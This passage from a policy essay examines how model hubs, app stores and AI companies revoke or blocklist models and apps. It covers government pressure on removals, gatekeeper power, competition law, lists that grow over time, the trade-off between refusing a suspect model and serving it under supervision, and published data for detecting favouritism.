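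GSMA's rule on removal is less worth copying. Only the organisation that blocklisted a phone can remove it, which protects the list from thieves but leaves a wrongly blocked buyer dependent on a company they may never have dealt with. For AI models, an independent reviewer should be able to remove an entry if the hub that added it doesn't respond within a few days.

Developers also need a way to check a model before they build on it. A free public lookup could show whether any hub had revoked a particular file, why, and whether an appeal was pending. It would miss altered copies. It would have warned the developer who chose Alder-Free from a menu, but only if the gateway disclosed which file it was running.

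## Preventing overreach and dependence on a few gatekeepers

If every hub and provider checked a shared registry, a justified refusal would be much harder to escape, but so would a mistaken or self-serving one. The danger is greatest with gatekeepers, companies whose refusal is hard to get around because few alternatives exist. Officials can press a gatekeeper to remove their critics' work. The company can use a safety rule against its competitors, and a list made for the worst material can grow to cover things that are merely unpopular.

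### Political pressure

In 2023 Hugging Face removed several models that generated audio of China's president, Xi Jinping, singing. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, it left up essentially the same kind of models of Joe Biden, then the US president. A co-founder who removed one of the Xi models said that the software behind it prohibited use for "political purposes" and that Hugging Face's own terms banned impersonation without consent. The impersonation ban applied equally to the Biden models.

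China had recently blocked Hugging Face, so the company had a motive to please Beijing, but its inconsistent treatment of Xi and Biden models doesn't by itself show that Chinese officials asked for the removals. Hugging Face may have received complaints about Xi models and none about Biden models. Supporters of revocation can fairly argue that a ban on impersonation is reasonable and that the company should have applied it to both presidents. To enforce such a ban consistently, a hub would have to look for similar models each time it removes one that impersonates a politician. This would take staff time and might remove a lot of harmless satire.

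The pressure was much more open over ICEBlock, an iPhone app for anonymously reporting where US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers are. The app wasn't an AI product, but an app store could remove an AI app the same way. Apple approved ICEBlock in April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bondi, Noem Sued for Pushing Apple to Block Anti-ICE App*, and removed it on 2 October. Pam Bondi, then the attorney general, said, "We reached out to Apple today demanding they remove the ICEBlock app." Reuters' *Apple removes ICE tracking apps after pressure by Trump administration* (2025) called the removal a rare case of apps coming down at the US government's demand. Google removed similar apps the same day but said the Justice Department hadn't approached it.

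Tsai (2025), in *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store*, pointed out that Apple's removal of ICEBlock would eventually end its use, because the app had no website or Android version. People who already had the app could keep it, but they couldn't get updates or move it to a new phone. When Apple removed a map app from its store during the 2019 Hong Kong protests, people could still use the map's website.

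Apple defended the removal in a July 2026 letter to Representative Jamie Raskin, a Democrat, saying that concerns about "agent safety" had prompted the decision (MacRumors, *Apple Explains Why It Removed ICE Tracking Apps Last Year*, 2026). These included concerns the administration had raised after a fatal shooting at an ICE office in Dallas (Sellers, *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over fears of agents’ safety*, 2026). Raskin challenged that explanation in a September reply.

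On 17 April 2026, Judge Jorge Alonso of the federal court in Chicago found that officials had probably coerced Facebook into disabling a group used to report ICE sightings and Apple into removing Eyes Up, an app for sharing videos of ICE operations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Government Likely Violated First Amendment* (2026) quotes the ruling at length. Both companies had previously reviewed and accepted the material, but they changed their positions immediately after officials contacted them, and the officials publicly took credit. Facebook had found only five rule-breaking items among the group's thousands of posts and tens of thousands of comments. Apple cited a guideline against "mean-spirited content", which it hadn't raised when it reviewed Eyes Up two months earlier.

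The government agreed to a permanent injunction on 12 November, according to *VICTORY*, a statement by FIRE, the free-speech group that represented the plaintiffs. The injunction restrains officials but doesn't require Apple or Facebook to restore anything. The Indiana Lawyer noted after the April ruling that the companies make that decision.

In a separate lawsuit by ICEBlock's developer, Joshua Aaron, the court had not ruled on the government's motion to dismiss by mid-November. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi*, the government argues that Aaron hasn't shown that Apple removed the app because of official criticism rather than its own judgement. Aaron cites Bondi's statement and says officials' warnings of an investigation made him abandon an Android version. If both claims are true, government pressure kept ICEBlock out of both major app stores.

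The police sometimes know about real dangers, which is a reason for stores to act quickly. Tsai notes that Apple already banned apps for reporting drink-driving checkpoints, so it also had a precedent. But if officials ask a store to remove something it has already approved, a reviewer who hasn't dealt with them should establish what has changed since the approval, and the store should publish the request. This would slow down some urgent removals, and publication could expose an investigation, so the police may need publication delayed by perhaps 90 days, with only a court able to extend that.

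### When the approved channel belongs to the maker

An approved channel can be the maker's own paid service. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked third-party coding tools such as OpenCode from running on its Claude subscriptions. These tools replace the software around the model, and some had been identifying themselves to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code, its own coding program. An Anthropic engineer said that this broke the company's terms, and that the tools produced unusual traffic without the usual diagnostic data, which made customers' problems hard to trace. Anthropic's abuse filters had triggered bans on some of those customers, which the company reversed. In April it stopped subscriptions from covering outside agents such as OpenClaw, saying it hadn't built the plans for that use.

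Customers could still use these tools through Anthropic's API, which charges by the amount of text and can cost a heavy user far more than a subscription. A company is entitled to decide what a subscription includes, and it has a fair reason to act against a program that impersonates another. But if it will serve the same tool at a higher price, it isn't refusing the tool because it is dangerous. Anthropic's stated reasons were mostly technical and commercial, and rules made for such reasons should stay out of a safety policy. Keeping them separate takes little effort, although a company with mixed motives can still present a commercial rule as a safety rule.

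Google has a stronger safety argument for its developer verification programme. In August 2025 it announced that certified Android phones would install apps only from developers who had registered and proved their identity, including apps from outside its own store. It scheduled the rule to begin in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026 and to reach other countries from 2027. Google said it had found over 50 times more malware in apps from the open internet than in its own store, and that scammers return under new names after each removal. F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source apps, replied that it can't make volunteer developers register with Google and that the rule could end the project.

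Google then made two concessions. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 20 devices without proving their identity. Experienced users can turn on a setting that allows unregistered apps, after a 24-hour wait that makes it harder for a scammer to talk a victim through the steps in one call. That is a sensible compromise, because an honest user has to wait only one day, once. Even so, the programme gives Google considerable power. Verification lets Google decide which developers a phone trusts by default, while Play Integrity leaves it to each app to choose which phones to trust. A developer in Aaron's position would have to give Google a real name, and officials could then demand it.

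Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would put the leading model hub under the leading supplier of AI chips. The price is about $12.93 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for 12.93 bln USD* (2026). Nvidia would then set the rules for a site where its own models compete. It has more than 500 models there and describes itself as the site's largest contributor of open models and data. Huang promised in a blog post that Hugging Face would support models from every builder and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it, but rivals would find that promise hard to enforce.

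Nvidia has little reason to remove most models. It sells chips to nearly everyone who runs them, so it gains when people run more models, including those stripped of safeguards. It may therefore be more tempted to remove too few models than too many. The exception is models tuned for competitors' chips. The hub could rank those lower in its search results without removing them, and few people would notice.

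### What competition law can do

EU law prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position. For a long time, a rival that was refused access to a dominant company's facility usually had to show that the facility was indispensable to its business. The EU's Court of Justice relaxed this requirement in a February 2025 ruling about Android Auto, Google's software for car screens. Italy's competition authority had fined Google €102 million for refusing to make Android Auto work with an app for finding and booking electric-car chargers. The court held that if a dominant company has built a platform for others to use, refusing one of them can be an abuse even if the platform isn't indispensable. The company can still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security. A dominant model hub would probably also need a real security reason to refuse a modified model.

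American law offers less help to a developer refused by a single company. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court confirmed that even a monopolist has no general duty to deal with its rivals. Joint refusals are legally riskier, and a shared blocklist could count as one. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit and their allies tried to keep plastic conduit out of an influential fire-safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal to allow plastic conduit lost 394 to 390. The Supreme Court held that the steel makers could be liable under antitrust law.

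Hubs that share a blocklist should therefore let an organization in which no AI company has a vote decide what is listed. This would lose some expertise, since competitors often know most about a model's weaknesses. But they could still submit evidence, as Anthropic's researchers in effect did when they published their tests of GLM-5.3.

The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on gatekeepers without requiring proof of abuse first. It uses "gatekeeper" in a narrower legal sense, for very large companies that the European Commission has designated, such as Apple and Google's parent, Alphabet. These companies must let people install apps and app stores from outside their own stores, though they may take strictly necessary and proportionate steps to protect the device. They must also publish fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory conditions for access to their app stores, including a way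 to settle disputes. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. A developer whose app runs on a modified model could use these duties to challenge an arbitrary delisting. Google's verification rule may also have to meet the proportionality test when it reaches Europe.

Hugging Face probably falls outside the Act. The usual thresholds include 45 million monthly users in the EU, far more than Hugging Face has worldwide. The Commission can designate a smaller company, but only after a market investigation that is supposed to take about a year. Merger control would be quicker. An authority reviewing Nvidia's purchase could turn Huang's promises into binding conditions.

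### Lists that grow

In 2004 the British telecoms company BT introduced a filter called Cleanfeed to block web pages that a charity, the Internet Watch Foundation, had listed as showing child sexual abuse. In 2011 film studios persuaded the High Court to order BT to use the same technology against Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. By 2014 the court was ordering internet providers to block sites selling counterfeit luxury goods. These orders did not require extending the charity's list. BT had already built the filter and could block another site at little cost, which made the studios' request easier to grant.

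Lawful adult material is especially exposed to overreach. In July 2025 the games site itch.io hid all its adult games from search after a campaign against a game depicting sexual violence led payment companies to review the site. Most of the hidden games were unrelated to the game that started the campaign. Payment companies also pushed Civitai into its wider bans.

A blocklist of stripped models could grow in the same way. It might start with models that help people build weapons or break into computers, then add those that write erotica, then the stripped copies that researchers use to study refusal. Companies whose products other developers have imitated would be tempted to add distilled models, even though these may be no more dangerous than any others.

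People who favour revocation can answer that a list should sometimes expand to cover new harms. A list drawn up in 2023 for sexual deepfakes would not have covered the models that could build working cyberattacks by 2026. To allow for this, the list keeper can keep a separate list for each kind of harm, so that a hub can adopt one without the others. It can also consult the public before starting a new list. Consultation takes months, so the keeper also needs an emergency power to add a category for, say, 90 days.

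### Whether restriction makes things less safe

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, objects to restriction more broadly. Gomes argues that limiting access to open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative moves the risk out of auditors' sight, as people turn to unapproved tools, smuggled chips or providers outside Western rules. Restriction also makes poorer countries more dependent on foreign companies. Only 30 countries have public cloud regions with AI chips, and China and the United States have 49 of the 101 such regions. For most other countries, a model they can download is the most practical way to run AI under their own control.

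Gomes supports the point about displacement with evidence from neighbouring fields. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These findings show that people get round restrictions, but they don't show how much use the restrictions prevented, and neither is about a hub that refuses a particular model. Gomes's argument also concerns restrictions on open weights in general, whereas a ministry in Brasília that can't get Alder-Free from a hub can still download Alder.

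A host still has to choose between refusing a suspect model and serving it under supervision. Let *d* again be the share that moves elsewhere, here counting only misuse, and *m* the share that monitoring would catch. Refusal leaves *d* of the original misuse. If the host serves the model and closes the accounts it catches, those customers can move elsewhere too, so the misuse that remains is

1 − *m* + *md*.

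Supervision leaves at least as much misuse as refusal unless catching people stops them for good, for example because the host's records lead to an arrest. Refusal leaves a share *d*, the proportion of refused customers who go elsewhere. If *d* is 70% and monitoring catches 40% of misuse, refusal leaves 70% of the misuse and supervision leaves 88% (the 60% it misses plus the 28% that moves elsewhere after being caught). If everyone caught stopped for good, supervision would leave only 60%. For a very large model that few companies can run, *d* might be only 20%, and monitoring would have to stop more than 80% of misuse permanently to do better than refusal.

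The calculation leaves out honest customers, who would lose a service if the host refused the model instead of supervising it. It also counts misuse as equally harmful wherever it happens. Accounting for both would strengthen the case for supervision, so a host might reasonably supervise a security-testing model even if refusing it would prevent slightly more misuse.

Gomes doesn't oppose duties on large hosts, and suggests making platforms liable if they host models on hardware that can't attest to what it is running. But the proposal relies mainly on chips, which would log large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved installations and check in regularly with an oversight body. Most existing chips can't do all this, and Gomes acknowledges that frontier chips come essentially from one designer, Nvidia, and one manufacturer, TSMC. Enforcement through hardware would therefore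 give even more power to the company that is buying the main hub.

The point about dependence is stronger than the one about displacement. Few companies can run the largest models, so a customer who is wrongly refused has few alternatives. That justifies stricter procedural duties for the largest hosts than for a small hub.

### What the safeguards cost

Published criteria should describe something a reviewer can test for, such as working instructions for making a nerve agent, because a phrase like "mean-spirited content" can fit almost anything. However, people design around precise criteria, and new dangers won't match the old wording. A hub can keep a general clause for those cases if it publishes each use of the clause and, within six months, either writes a specific rule or restores the model.

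Research and security testing need an explicit exemption because the law gives researchers little protection from a company's refusal. In 2024 the US Copyright Office considered a request to let people who test AI systems for bias and other faults bypass technical protections. It recommended against the request, largely because the researchers' main problem was that platforms could suspend their accounts, which copyright law doesn't control. A research exemption is the easiest safeguard to abuse, since anyone can claim to be a researcher. Hubs could accept a reference from a university, an employer or an established security group, and should let independent testers qualify through their published work. The model's maker shouldn't have a veto, because some of the research will embarrass it.

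Entries on a shared list should expire, just as temporary suspensions should. If entries lapse after a year unless someone renews them, and each review takes half an hour, reviewing a list of 10,000 entries takes 5,000 hours a year, or between two and three full-time reviewers. One review can cover all identical copies of a model, and the list's keeper should review the most capable models first.

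An outside auditor can check a hub's removals with far less work than the hub can. If the auditor draws 300 removals at random and finds no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 1%. The auditor should choose the sample, and someone other than the hub should choose the auditor. But an audit of removals alone will miss favouritism, because it doesn't cover the models the hub decided to keep.

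A right to move elsewhere limits the damage when other safeguards fail. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has let cloud customers transfer their data and other digital assets to a new provider, normally with no more than two months' notice and a 30-day transition. This helps a company that stores its own model with a cloud host, but does little for one that fine-tuned a closed model through the maker's API, because the maker won't hand over the weights. Hubs should likewise let uploaders retrieve their files after a removal. If a hub removes a lawful model simply because it doesn't want to host it, the old page could link to the model's new location, but such a link would defeat the purpose of removing a model that builds cyberattacks.

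Of these safeguards, testable criteria and outside audits probably achieve the most for the money and effort they require. The right to move matters most where a gatekeeper has few competitors, but it is also hardest to use there.

### How overreach would show in the data

The Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online platforms to send their statements of reasons to a public database. This helps, but the database records only what platforms restricted, so it couldn't have shown that Hugging Face removed models of Xi and kept models of Biden. A hub also needs to publish figures on the models it reviewed and left up.

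| Possible overreach | Figures to publish | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political pressure | Dates of approval, official contact and removal | Approved material comes down within days of the contact | Officials supplied new evidence |
| Favouring the owner's products | Test failures and removals, by publisher | Rivals' failures lead to removal more often | Rivals' failures were more serious |
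| Gradual widening | Removals under each criterion, by year | The original criterion accounts for a shrinking share | The worst models have become rarer |
| Abuse by complainants | Reversals on appeal, by complainant | The hub reverses most removals that one company requested | That company reports unusually hard cases |

Raw removal rates can exaggerate or hide favouritism. Suppose a hub's owner also publishes models. In a year, the hub reviews 2,000 models from competitors and removes 60 (3%), and reviews 1,000 of the owner's models and removes 10 (1%). Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times, so the hub looks biased towards its owner. But if 80 of the competitors' models and 14 of the owner's had failed the same safety test, the hub removed 75% and 71% of the failures, which is nearly equal treatment. If 40 of the owner's models had failed instead,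 the hub removed only 25% of them, and competitors would have good reason to complain.
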